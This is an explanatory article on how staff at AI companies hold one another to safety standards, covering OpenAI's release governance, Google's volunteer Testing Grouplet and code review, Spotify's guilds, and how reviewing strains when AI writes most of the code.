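# How staff hold one another to safety standards inside AI companies, and whether their objections change releases

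## What it means to hold AI engineers to account from inside the company

Internal accountability at an AI company is how the people who build AI systems answer to one another for safety decisions, and how their managers answer to them. Some of it is voluntary, such as a guild, where employees from different teams who share a practice work to improve it. Some of it is part of the engineering process, such as requiring a change to pass review before it goes in. The rest is mostly dated records of who decided what and policies on how to raise a concern.

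Suppose an engineer has worked on a model that launches in two weeks and thinks it is not ready. Who has to listen, and who can stop the launch? At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published rules require an internal committee to review evidence about the gravest risks and require the company to look into complaints that it broke its own safety policy. Only the chief executive (or someone the chief executive designates) and the board can stop the release.

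In technology companies, "staff" ordinarily means all employees below executive level, including researchers, engineers, testers and policy analysts. In a job title, it is a rank. A "staff engineer" is a senior technical specialist who manages nobody but whose opinion on a design usually influences several teams. This influence is informal, and OpenAI's published release rules give the rank no special power over a launch.

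### Actor, forum, explanation, consequences

People often use "accountable" as a compliment, meaning roughly open and responsible. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, set that sense aside in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) because it is so hard to test. He wanted to establish whether European Union officials answered to anyone, so he defined accountability more narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences.

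In a release decision, the actor is the executive who approves the launch or, one level down, the team that vouches for the model. The forum is whoever can make them answer, whether a colleague who reviews the work, a safety committee or the board. The duty to explain can be formal, such as a rule that someone must write down why a risk is acceptable, or informal, such as an expectation that a research lead will take questions at a company meeting. Either way, the actor must be obliged to explain, so an executive who circulates a launch memo but takes no questions has not accounted to the staff for the decision.

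Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who want at least the possibility of a sanction, since otherwise the actor is only supplying information. For him, consequences include formal discipline, a ruined reputation, and a veto, where the forum blocks or amends the decision. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later book chapter, presents the same three steps as the usual breakdown and allows for rewards as well as penalties.

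The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. Bovens gives the example of ombudsmen and audit offices, which can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually have to leave enforcement to a parliament. Advisory reviewers at an AI company are in much the same position. They can find a problem, but the decision-maker may set aside their findings, so they depend on someone with more power to act.

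Bovens treats accountability as retrospective. People account for what they have done, and consultation beforehand is a form of participation. On a strict reading, then, the engineer with two weeks to go is taking part in a decision rather than holding anyone to account. But Bovens softens this by noting that ministers may have to defend a position to parliament before they negotiate it, and that officials who expect a hostile hearing adjust early. A review before release fits that pattern fairly well, because the team is accounting for tests it has already run and a plan it has already drawn up. The example of the officials also suggests that a warning is worth more when the executive expects to have to explain later why he or she ignored it.

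The other qualification is what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a large organisation's decisions that outsiders struggle to tell who is answerable for them. A forum can hold responsible the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member, or each person for their own part. Bovens finds the last option the most morally defensible. It is also the hardest in practice, because somebody has to be able to reconstruct who ran which test, who read the result and who signed off.

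### Peers, managers and outsiders

In peer accountability, one engineer explains a change or a test result to another who does comparable work. The closest category in Bovens's scheme is professional accountability, where a professional body sets a code and enforces it through peer review. Doctors, for example, answer to disciplinary tribunals. AI engineers mostly have no equivalent body, so any binding standards have to come from their employer or from each other.

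An engineer normally answers to a manager, who answers to a director, and so on up the chain. Staff who question a release want to reverse this by having an executive justify a decision to people whose pay and promotion that executive controls. Bovens's definition allows this, since a forum need not be the actor's boss, just as a court is not the boss of the officials it judges. But employees lack a court's independence, so protection from retaliation (punishment for raising a concern) matters a great deal for them and hardly at all for a court.

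The company also answers to outsiders, including regulators, customers and the press. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety rules and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of those rules, although what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. Inside the company, such laws matter mainly because they give staff published rules to cite when they object to a launch. It is harder for a manager to dismiss an objection that a launch would breach the company's published policy than a general worry about the launch.

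### From training to release

The published policy in question is usually a safety framework, in which a developer sets out which risks it measures and what safeguards each level of risk requires. Twelve companies had published one when Stelling and colleagues compared them. The frameworks apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Companies differ in the details, but at OpenAI the path to release runs roughly like this:

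1. Training. Researchers train the model and watch how it behaves. Staff can intervene very directly at this stage, at least when an alarm goes off. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

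2. Internal use. Employees work with the model before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats this as a stage of its own, between research and external deployment, with its own alignment tests (checks that the model behaves as its developers intend) and close monitoring. Employees who use the model every day may notice faults that no test looks for. Outsiders see very little of this stage. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, found governance of it apparently absent and proposed that companies set up a dedicated team and an oversight board for internal deployment.

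3. Capability tests. Before deployment, every model that falls under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) goes through automated tests for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how a reader interprets them. That clause is a real opening for the engineer. Someone who thinks that a test understated what the model can do has a place to write it down, if he or she has a hand in the report or can persuade a colleague who does.

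4. Safety review. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, the OpenAI body that reviews risk evidence and makes recommendations to leadership. If the model has reached what OpenAI calls High capability, the group also assesses a Safeguards Report, which covers the protections in place, how well they work and how much risk remains. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a different form of release.

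5. Approval. The chief executive or a designated person decides. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, adds that it documents why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail.

6. After release. OpenAI publishes a system card, its report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Staff can still escalate a suspected safety incident, and OpenAI lists employee escalation among the ways in which it detects one.

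These stages overlap, and work may have to stop earlier than the list suggests. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, but one at the higher Critical level needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

During training, a serious alarm leads to a pause unless staff can clear it. At release, however, leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, and OpenAI states explicitly that the group has no power to "filibuster". Doubt alone does not stop a release two weeks before launch, so an engineer's doubts probably have the most force earlier, when staff are still deciding whether a particular run is safe to continue.

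### Who advises and who decides

The Safety Advisory Group has the most detailed role in OpenAI's rules. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the 2025 Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described the group as a cross-functional body that evaluates risk levels, thresholds and mitigation strategies. In Bovens's terms, it can question and judge, but others must impose any consequences. Its independence is also limited, because the executives who must justify a launch choose the people who examine the justification. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI describes the members as leaders within the company, so they are not the engineer's peers.

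OpenAI's Preparedness team has assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. Whether or not it did, a committee that judges evidence needs someone else to have the time and standing to gather it.

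The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above the chief executive. The committee can review release decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The board's power to reverse a decision is the only veto in the published arrangement that leadership does not hold. When OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent, under the computer scientist Zico Kolter, it said that company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The people whose decision is under review therefore also supply much of the information about it, and an engineer's objection may not reach the committee unless leadership passes it on or the engineer finds another route.

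Ordinary OpenAI employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. They may also report suspected violations of the framework, or concerns about how the company implements it, and OpenAI promises to track such reports and investigate them appropriately. The summary provides transparency, which Bovens regards as necessary but not sufficient for accountability, because nobody has to answer the employee's follow-up questions. The reporting right goes further, but an engineer who believes that a team skipped a required test has a much stronger complaint than one who accepts that everybody followed the rules but thinks the rules are too lax. OpenAI lists only the Safety Advisory Group, executives and senior office-holders such as the general counsel and the head of Preparedness as able to propose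 changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, so the second engineer would first have to win over one of them.

The size of the feared harm matters too. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower bar, which includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI deals with many lesser harms through other policies. An engineer who thinks a chatbot will be bad for lonely users may be right and still have no case that the Safety Advisory Group would consider under either document.

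Other companies' rules are often less clear about who makes the final decision or holds a veto, a problem Stelling and colleagues found across the twelve frameworks. Only Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, documented in detail a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. The study scored written commitments, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse than its score. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework* to cover training and deployment together.

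### The absence of a safety guild

As of late 2026, no AI company appears to have publicly described a group it calls a safety guild. Such groups may exist informally, on an internal chat channel or around a shared testing tool, but outsiders have no published account of one to assess. The Safety Advisory Group deals with launches, but it is poor evidence of how a guild would work because its members are appointed, while whatever authority a guild has comes from engineers choosing to take part.

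The case for safety guilds therefore has to rest on evidence from their closest counterparts. Guilds in ordinary software companies are evidence of whether volunteers can agree on a standard and keep to it when they face deadlines of their own. Code review is evidence of what happens when a colleague's approval becomes compulsory. Some product teams also have champions, members who take on the added task of promoting security, ethics or safety, and their experience helps show whether one person can do that job among colleagues who want to ship. In most of these settings a mistake leads to a bug fix or an outage, and the company can usually reverse it, so the results may only partly apply to the launch of a frontier model.

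## Volunteer engineering groups that set standards

Employees join a guild because they share a practice, such as testing or web development, and want to get better at it. Researchers usually call such a group a community of practice. Tobisch, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Which Factors Influence the Success of Communities of Practices*, contrast it with a project team, which differs in its purpose, membership, boundaries, motivation or lifespan. A project team usually has something to deliver and a manager who picks its members. Guild members choose to join, and the group lasts for as long as they find it useful.

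Members of a volunteer engineering guild mostly argue with other engineers about how to do the work, and they have only as much authority as those engineers allow them. A committee, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, instead gets its authority from management. A union represents employees to their employer and can bargain for them, mostly over pay and conditions.

Google's Testing Grouplet is one of the better documented guilds. Its members spent 2005 to 2010 persuading the company's engineers to write automated tests.

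### Google's Testing Grouplet

An automated test is a short program that runs part of a larger program with a known input and checks the result. In 2005 few Google engineers wrote them, and the consequences were worst for the Google Web Server, the program that answers search queries. According to Bender, in *Testing Overview*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, more than 80% of the server's releases at one point contained bugs that affected users and that engineers had to roll back. The team's lead, Bharat Mediratta, then required tests with every new change. Within a year emergency releases fell by half, even though the team was making more changes than ever.

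That rule was compulsory and came from someone with authority over the code. IT Revolution (2016), the publisher of *The DevOps Handbook*, traces the Grouplet to the web server team's wish to spread its practices to the rest of Google, so the volunteers' best example came from a mandate. They considered asking senior leadership for a similar company-wide mandate but decided against it. As Bender explains, orders about how to write code went against Google's culture, and the volunteers expected an order to slow them down. They also thought that engineers who chose to write tests would keep doing so without being made to.

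The fullest inside account is *Goto Fail, Heartbleed, and Unit Testing Culture* (2014), by Mike Bland, a Google engineer who joined the group in 2005. He describes volunteers with little funding and no direct authority, who worked in their "20% time", the part of the week that Google let engineers spend on projects they chose. Colleagues said they had no time to test, or that their code was too hard to test. Bland thinks these objections had some basis. Many developers had never learned to write tests, and Google's tools were straining under the company's growth, so adding tests to old code was difficult.

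The group started with fairly conventional methods, such as talks, training and free books. Mediratta later admitted in *Testing on the Toilet* that the weekly beer parties were fun but too inefficient. In the talk *Making Software Quality Visible*, Bland (2023) recalls that people often left the books unread, and that the group then turned from a "book club" into an "activist group".

New engineers were easier to reach. From 2005, Google's orientation programme included an hour on automated testing, usually followed by a practical session. The instructors presented testing as standard practice at the company, although it wasn't yet. The new hires didn't know that, so they joined their teams, wrote tests and asked their colleagues why they didn't do the same. Google was hiring so fast that within a year or two the engineers who had taken the class outnumbered those who had joined before it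 began. A company that hires slowly could not copy this part of the plan.

The group's best-known idea began as a joke. In April 2006, volunteers put up a one-page guide to testing in the programming language Python in toilet stalls across Google. Some employees complained on mailing lists that this invaded their personal space, but the volunteers didn't mind because the complaints at least got people talking about testing. *Testing on the Toilet* became a weekly newsletter and has had several hundred issues. The group recruited new hires to post it in their own buildings, promising them books or T-shirts.

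### The Test Certified ladder

Individuals could learn from the newsletter, but it gave a team with a large, untested program no obvious place to start. In 2006 the Grouplet introduced Test Certified, a series of levels that a team could complete one at a time. The volunteers designed each level to take no more than a quarter, so that a team could include it in its ordinary plans. There were three levels at first and eventually five.

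Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Google Test Certified* has the most detailed list of requirements, but it is a condensed second-hand summary, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate. "Coverage" is the share of the code that runs during the tests. A "small" test runs in a single process, which makes it fast and fairly reliable.

| Level | Main requirements | Minimum coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set up a server that keeps rebuilding and testing the program; sort tests by size; identify unreliable tests; choose a quick set of basic checks | None, but start measuring |
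| 2 | Release nothing while a test is failing; pass the basic checks before submitting a change | 50% of new code, with 10% from small tests |
| 3 | Write tests for every non-trivial change | 50% of new code from small tests alone |
| 4 | Run the basic checks automatically, in under 30 minutes; remove all unreliable tests | 40% of all code, with 25% from small tests |
| 5 | Add a test for every non-trivial bug fix; use the available analysis tools | 60% of all code, with 40% from small tests |

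Level 1 required little of a team, which had to identify its unreliable tests, for example, but not fix them. The main commitment came at Level 2, where, as Bland describes it, a team adopted a policy requiring tests for all new code and code changes. Teams joined voluntarily, but once a team had joined, the policy applied to every engineer on it. A colleague reviewing a change without tests could point to a rule the team had chosen for itself.

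Bender describes Level 5, the highest level, as covering every behaviour, but a 60% threshold would leave a good deal of code untested.

Teams could get help from volunteer mentors. Continuous Delivery 2.0 lists 578 mentors for more than 1,700 registered projects, or about one for every three. Accounts differ on who reviewed a team before it earned its level. According to a summary on BestHub, a site that republishes technical articles, the team went through a peer review once it thought it had met the requirements. According to Continuous Delivery 2.0's summary, *Google Test Certified Program*, the mentor conducted the review and granted the level. Both describe the process as informal. If the mentor did decide, the check was probably weaker, because someone who has spent months helping a team has a reason to pass it.

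An internal dashboard showed every team's level, and teams soon began competing to move up. The Grouplet also gave teams that signed up a glowing lamp that changed colour when their program failed its tests. Bland writes approvingly of the "playful 'shaming' culture" that followed, in which colleagues held one another to account for failed tests. A damaged reputation was more or less the only consequence on Bovens's list that the volunteers could impose.

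From late 2006 to early 2009, Google also paid a team of developers, the Test Mercenaries, to work full-time helping other teams move up the ladder. Ideally, two of them would join a team for three months. Bland says that their success varied from team to team and was hard to measure. Google's Engineering Productivity department also backed the programme. The last big push came in March 2010, when Google introduced a central system, built by two of its official tools teams, that ran every affected test within minutes of a change. After that, by Bland's account, nearly every development team was working at Level 3, whether or not it had formally enrolled.

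In 2015 (2016 according to Continuous Delivery 2.0), Google replaced Test Certified with Project Health, an automated system that continuously collects dozens of measurements and scores each project from one to five. Almost every team that runs automated builds gets a score without applying for one. Continuous Delivery 2.0 says Google made the change because most projects stopped climbing after Level 3 and some slipped back once they had their certificate. A certificate only shows that a team met the standard when it was checked. Anyone designing a safety ladder should probably take both problems seriously.

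### How much the volunteers changed

The halving of emergency releases occurred in one team under a compulsory rule, so it is evidence that testing worked at the web server but little evidence of whether volunteers could spread it. For the wider programme, Bender reports that Test Certified helped more than 1,500 projects improve their testing culture. Continuous Delivery 2.0 reports that over 1,200 projects reached one of the five levels, which would mean that up to 500 registered projects never reached any.

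These are mostly counts of participation, and they come from people with some stake in the result. Bland calls himself "immeasurably proud" of what the group did. Participating teams often credited the programme with better productivity, but no one has published a comparison with similar teams that stayed out. During the same years, Google's tools also became much faster, and testing was spreading through the rest of the industry, so new hires increasingly arrived expecting to do it.

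Still, some of the change can be traced to the group's own rules. Two engineers in Google's advertising division had written a server that continuously rebuilt and tested their project, and other teams adopted it partly because Level 1 required such a server. Nearly every team also ended up with a written testing policy, which Bland attributes to Level 2. Testing probably became normal sooner because of the volunteers, but they probably could not have reached nearly every team without the people Google paid to build better tools.

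Bland joined Apple in November 2018 and helped start a similar volunteer group there, the Quality Culture Initiative. He expected the lessons from Google to save years, but they didn't, and he came to regard his Google model as too complicated to use at the start of such an effort. Volunteers would have different habits to change at each company. Apple's engineers, for example, already tested a great deal, but mostly by imitating a user, and many were confident that they were already the best.

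### Who turns up: the guilds at Spotify

The Google account comes from participants, who gave it after the effort had succeeded. Spotify, the music streaming company, let outside researchers study its guilds while they were running, and the results are more mixed. *Spotify Guilds* (2019), by Darja Šmite, Nils Brede Moe and colleagues, described how the company used guilds to share knowledge and make collective decisions. A follow-up study the next year examined how many members took part.

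The follow-up looked at four company-funded guilds, which covered agile coaching (helping teams plan and organise their work), web development, backend development and the programming language C++. The researchers interviewed and surveyed members, and compared event attendance with membership of the guilds' chat channels. About 60% of Spotify's employees reportedly had some tie to at least one guild. That figure overstates involvement in engineering guilds, because Spotify also has guilds for cycling and coffee, and a tie can be just a subscription to a channel. On average, only about 20% of members attended regular meetings.

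Members often said they lacked the time. Some also felt that managers did not recognise the work, and one said of the volunteers that "we lose them to the tribe work that is valued" (a tribe is Spotify's name for a group of related teams). These problems got worse as the company grew from a few hundred engineers in one place to several thousand across six sites. Members at the web guild's two main locations could not agree on what web development was.

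The guilds had some use despite low attendance. The backend guild held no scheduled meetings, yet more than 40 volunteers answered questions in its chat channel. Most inactive members reported some benefits, though fewer than active members did. However, the survey measured what people thought they gained, not whether a guild improved anyone's code. Active members may also have reported more benefits because people who already found a guild useful attended more often.

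Groups at other companies have had similar trouble to Spotify's. Tobisch and colleagues interviewed 39 people in 18 organisations during 2023 and early 2024, and found that poor attendance and lack of time were among the most common barriers. At one large software company, some meetings drew four or six people, though many more were invited. At a car company, a guild struggled because members' departments would not give them time for it. Most of the interviewees led or belonged to such groups, so if anything they had reason to describe them favourably.

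Attendance matters more when a guild sets rules than when it shares tips. Spotify's C++ guild found that some teams affected by a decision had nobody at the meeting, which made it hard to make good decisions about future development.

Suppose an AI company has 100 teams of equal size and a safety guild with 300 members, of whom 20%, or 60 people, are active. Even if each active member comes from a different team, 40 teams have no active member. In practice, some teams will have three and others none. If the active members are spread at random, each team has a chance of about 55% (0.99 to the power of 60) of having none, so the guild would hear from only about 45 teams. To hear from 95 teams under the same assumption, it would need about 300 active members, which is the entire guild.

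### Deciding by request for comments

Meetings are therefore a poor way for a guild to adopt a standard. Spotify's guilds often used a request for comments instead. Any member could write up a proposed technical change on a shared template, add it to a central repository and send it to the whole guild. Other members asked questions and suggested changes when they had time, which improved the proposal. The document stayed available afterwards.

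At an AI company, an engineer might propose requiring every team to rerun all prompts that previously produced a harmful answer before updating a model. A team in another country could reply that this would take them three days. The engineer might then limit the rule to the most serious failures, and anyone who asked a year later why it left out the others could read the exchange.

This helps with the 40 missing teams, because they no longer need someone free at the right hour. But they still might not read the proposal, and their silence could mean that they agree or that the message arrived during a launch. A guild that wants to bind other teams would do better to require a named reply from each, even if it is only "no objection".

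Written comments also leave open who decides when they conflict. Tobisch and colleagues summarise studies of the telecoms company Ericsson that list decision-making authority among the marks of a successful community and limited authority among the problems. A guild may not need the power to give orders, but members seem less likely to keep coming if nothing they agree on takes effect.

### Whether peers can enforce a safety standard

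The case for a safety guild is that engineers could hold one another to a standard without any formal power, provided that four things are true:

1. Peers see defects early.

2. Colleagues value their respect.

3. Anyone competent can check whether a team has met the standard.

4. Managers let the work take time.

Google's Testing Grouplet had all four to a fair degree. Each would be harder for a safety guild at an AI company to get.

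Engineers can miss defects in a model even though they work more closely with it than a committee that receives a report about it. Heartbleed, a flaw in the software that protects much of the web's traffic, let attackers read secret data from a server's memory. A colleague had reviewed the change that introduced it in January 2012, but the flaw survived until 2014. Peers often share the same assumptions and, on a late project, the same deadline. Bland argues that this is why engineers need a standard as well as good colleagues, and after the flaw was discovered he wrote a simple test that reproduced it. But a testing standard only helps with the kinds of failure that somebody has thought to test for.

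Respect is a less dependable incentive. At Google, a public ladder made testing a matter of pride, but an engineer who asks for a delay two weeks before a launch may lose the team's respect. The Spotify studies also suggest that volunteers drift towards the work their managers value. A guild can offset this a little by giving the engineer colleagues outside the team whose respect doesn't depend on the launch, especially if some of them are senior enough for the team to care what they think.

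Volunteer groups also need time. Google let engineers spend a fifth of their time on such work, and testing saved teams much of that time later by reducing evening emergencies. This gave managers a selfish reason to allow it. They often lack that reason with safety work, because a model's harmful answer may hurt a stranger months later, while a skipped software test tends to hurt the team that skipped it soon afterward. Companies could compensate by counting guild work in performance reviews or reserving hours for it, but managers who grant the time can also take it back when a competitor launches first.

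The four premises also omit what may be the most serious problem, which is that with a frontier model, one team's refusal could matter more than 99 teams' compliance. A voluntary standard might improve ordinary practice across a company and still fail at the one launch where it was needed. The Testing Grouplet concentrated on people who were willing and, as Bland says, "largely ignored" its loudest opponents. That was sensible for testing, because a team that refused to test mostly suffered from its own bugs.

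The example of another Google volunteer group, the Readability Grouplet, suggests a way around this. The group ran a process in which engineers had to show that they could write code in the company's style. Google's source control system, which stores all code changes, enforced the process by making it very cumbersome to keep working in a language without that approval. A safety guild could work the same way if the company agreed to build the guild's checks into the release process, although its power would then no longer be informal.

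### Whether model safety can be checked like test coverage

The remaining premise is that somebody can check the standard. The other premises depend heavily on this one, because colleagues can only shame a team for missing a target if they can tell that it missed.

Code coverage is easy to check because a program has a known number of lines, and a tool can count how many of them ran during tests. But Bender warns that running a line of code is different from verifying that it did the right thing, so a team can reach 60% with tests that check almost nothing. For a language model, the percentage of behaviour tested has no clear meaning, because no one can list everything that users might type.

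Random variation in test results is another difficulty. Google treated a test that sometimes passed and sometimes failed as faulty, and required teams at Level 4 to remove every such test. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the variation often comes from the model rather than the test. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a team that tries it 100 times will see nothing wrong about 90% of the time. The team would need roughly 3,000 attempts at that single prompt, all without a dangerous answer, to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000.

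Google never automated all its checks on ordinary software either. It pays people to run real searches and judge the results, and Bender thinks humans are better than automated systems at finding complex security holes. After someone finds a hole, engineers add an automated test to catch it if it returns. AI engineers can do the same with a known failure if they measure how often it happens instead of relying on a simple pass-or-fail test.

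A safety guild could check whether a team ran the required tests on the version it meant to release, whether old failures had come back, and whether anyone had explained the bad results. A script could do most of these checks, and a dashboard could display the results. The guild would have to use its judgement to decide whether the team had tested for the right dangers, and a team that disagreed could not settle the argument with a measurement.

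## Peer review with the power to stop work

Code review can make a team wait, at least at companies where an engineer needs a colleague's approval before merging a change. A guild can persuade most teams to adopt a standard, but it cannot stop a reluctant team from going ahead.

That requirement makes a review blocking. In an advisory review, the author has to hear the criticism but may go ahead anyway. Sometimes the difference is only a software setting. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes Microsoft's CodeFlow tool, which tracked who had signed off on a change but let the author submit it without approval. Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, accepted a change only after a reviewer explicitly approved it.

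A reviewer who can stop work may still have little power. How much power reviewers have depends on who can stop work, on what grounds, who can overrule them, and whether overruling leaves a record. A safety reviewer whose veto a vice-president can cancel in a private phone call may have less influence than an adviser whose objections reach the board in writing.

### Code review at Google

Google gives its engineers a lot of freedom in how they work, but it requires all of them to take part in code review. According to Google's own account, almost every change needs one, apart from some changes to documentation and configuration. A review usually goes like this:

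1. The author writes a change and uploads it to the review tool, which shows how it differs from the existing code.

2. Automated checks look for common faults. The author reads the results and sends the change to one or more reviewers.

3. The reviewers comment on particular lines. They can mark a comment as optional or as something the author has to deal with.

4. The author revises the code or replies, and the reviewers look again if necessary.

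5. A reviewer marks the change "looks good to me", which means that the code does what the author claims and that another engineer can understand it.

6. The author submits the change, provided that it has every approval it needs and no comment is still open.

Any other engineer can give the approval in step 5. Google also requires approval from an owner of that part of the codebase, who decides whether the change belongs there, and from someone with "readability" in the programming language. Readability is the certification in Google's style that the Readability Grouplet ran. One reviewer can give all these approvals, and an engineer who is an owner and has readability needs only a colleague's "looks good to me". An intern could submit the same change but would also need an owner's approval. The power to block a change therefore depends on knowledge of the code, and an owner need not be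 anyone's manager.

Google also limits the grounds for blocking a change. If several approaches are equally good, the reviewer should accept the author's choice, and reviewers should approve a change that improves the code even if it could be better. Even so, engineers told Sadowski and colleagues about reviewers who dragged out reviews or withheld approval to make a colleague change their behaviour. A safety reviewer could misuse a veto in the same way, which is one reason to agree in advance on the grounds for using it.

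A developer who disagrees with a reviewer can argue the point or, presumably, ask another engineer. Bypassing an owner is harder, because only owners can approve changes to their part of the code. The review tool shows the results of automated checks, and if certain checks fail, the developer has to override them explicitly. The discussion stays available after the change goes in, so an engineer can look up years later who approved it and what they asked.

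Sadowski and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, interviewed 12 employees, surveyed 44 engineers and analysed about 9 million reviewed changes. The median change altered 24 lines, and fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer. All 44 engineers considered code review valuable, but only two said that the comments on their latest change had identified a bug. Google introduced review mainly to make engineers write code that others could understand, so finding few bugs does not necessarily mean that review is failing. The analysis left out changes without a reviewer, so it does not show how often engineers bypassed the review requirement.

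### Refusing to support a service

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, have a different kind of power. They carry out a production readiness review before they take on a service. According to Google Cloud, they first ask whether the service would benefit from their help, then look for faults in its design and operation that could prevent them from taking it over, and list the fixes they want made first. Such reviews typically cover security, how well a service copes with growth, and how its team would handle an outage or disaster, according to an engineer's account published by USENIX, a computing association.

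In the simplest form of review described in Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model*, the service has usually launched already. The site reliability engineers cannot stop the launch, but they can refuse to look after the service until its developers have improved it enough. Until then, the developers have to handle outages themselves. The chapter comes from an older edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, which the company has since completely rewritten, so the details may have changed.

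The refusal works because the site reliability engineers (SREs) control something the developers want. At an AI company, the engineers who run a model's servers or monitor it for misuse could set similar conditions. Researchers who only test a model and write a report have much less to withhold.

### Why engineers answer to a reviewer

Engineers have reasons to take review seriously besides a colleague's power to block their code. For *Accountability in Code Review* (2025), Alami, Jensen and Ernst interviewed 16 software engineers about why they feel answerable for the quality of their code. They identified four motives: personal standards, professional integrity, pride in the code and concern for their reputation.

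People may flatter themselves in interviews, so the researchers also ran four focus groups of five or six engineers. Each group first spent an hour reviewing code together. The engineer who wrote the code felt responsible for it at first, but the group began to share that responsibility once the review started. In the second hour, a large language model acted as the reviewer, and the shared responsibility broke down. The researchers concluded that "one cannot be accountable to an LLM".

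The study was small, and the model's review always came second, so fatigue or familiarity with the exercise may explain some of the difference. But the conclusion fits Bovens's definition of accountability. A model can prompt the author to explain a choice, but the author has no reputation with the model to lose. *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami et al., 2025) found that engineers reviewing with a model still felt responsible, but to their own professional standards rather than to their peers. That may be enough for a conscientious engineer, but a company usually requires review because it does not want to depend on everyone being conscientious, particularly just before a deadline.

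### When AI writes most of the code

Reviewers also need time to read what they approve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but someone still has to review the extra code.

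An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they merge. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with the code Claude writes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on what happens to reviewers. It studied another company, a mid-sized business software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that pass review and are added to the codebase). The data cover 802 developers, but most of the estimates use the 564 who were active for at least three months. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month,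 2.09 times the earlier average of 21.2.

If developers kept spending the same number of hours on review, the time per change would fall to 1/2.09, or about 48%, of what it had been. In Sadowski and colleagues' data, the median Google engineer spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing four changes, or roughly 39 minutes per change. At 48%, that would be about 19 minutes. The changes at He and colleagues' company also grew longer. Each developer changed about 2.4 times as many lines as before, so review time per line would fall further, to about 42% of its earlier level.

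The company spread reviews among more people and automated much of the work. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of changes that an automated reviewer checked rose from 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total had tripled, roughly nine times as many changes as before had no human reviewer.

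The share of changes on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from 39% to 21%, while about half still received an approval with no comment. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, so most of the extra reviewing consisted of approvals without comment. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically, which left no colleague able to block them.

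Yet the usual measures of quality barely changed. The merge rate slipped from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because careless approvals should let through more changes that visibly break something.

It is much weaker evidence that review still worked. A stable merge rate may only mean that reviewers kept approving. Even if the revert rate is flat, the number of reverts can grow with the number of changes, and He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times. Engineers also revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and they may fix it with another change instead. At an AI company, a bug in the code that scores a safety test could make a model look safer than it is. Because nothing would crash, engineers might not think to revert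 the change that caused it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered public code projects from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Humans reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI authorship, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Among contributors the study calls fleet operators, humans reviewed 40% of changes or less, depending on the sample, but their rate was only about 50% before coding agents arrived.

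Findings on speed also varied. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (2026) found that changes written by AI agents merged faster on average than human ones, but He and colleagues found that AI-written changes spent about 20% longer in review. More worryingly, *On Autopilot* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got these changes through faster than core members, the opposite of what Google's owner rule is meant to achieve.

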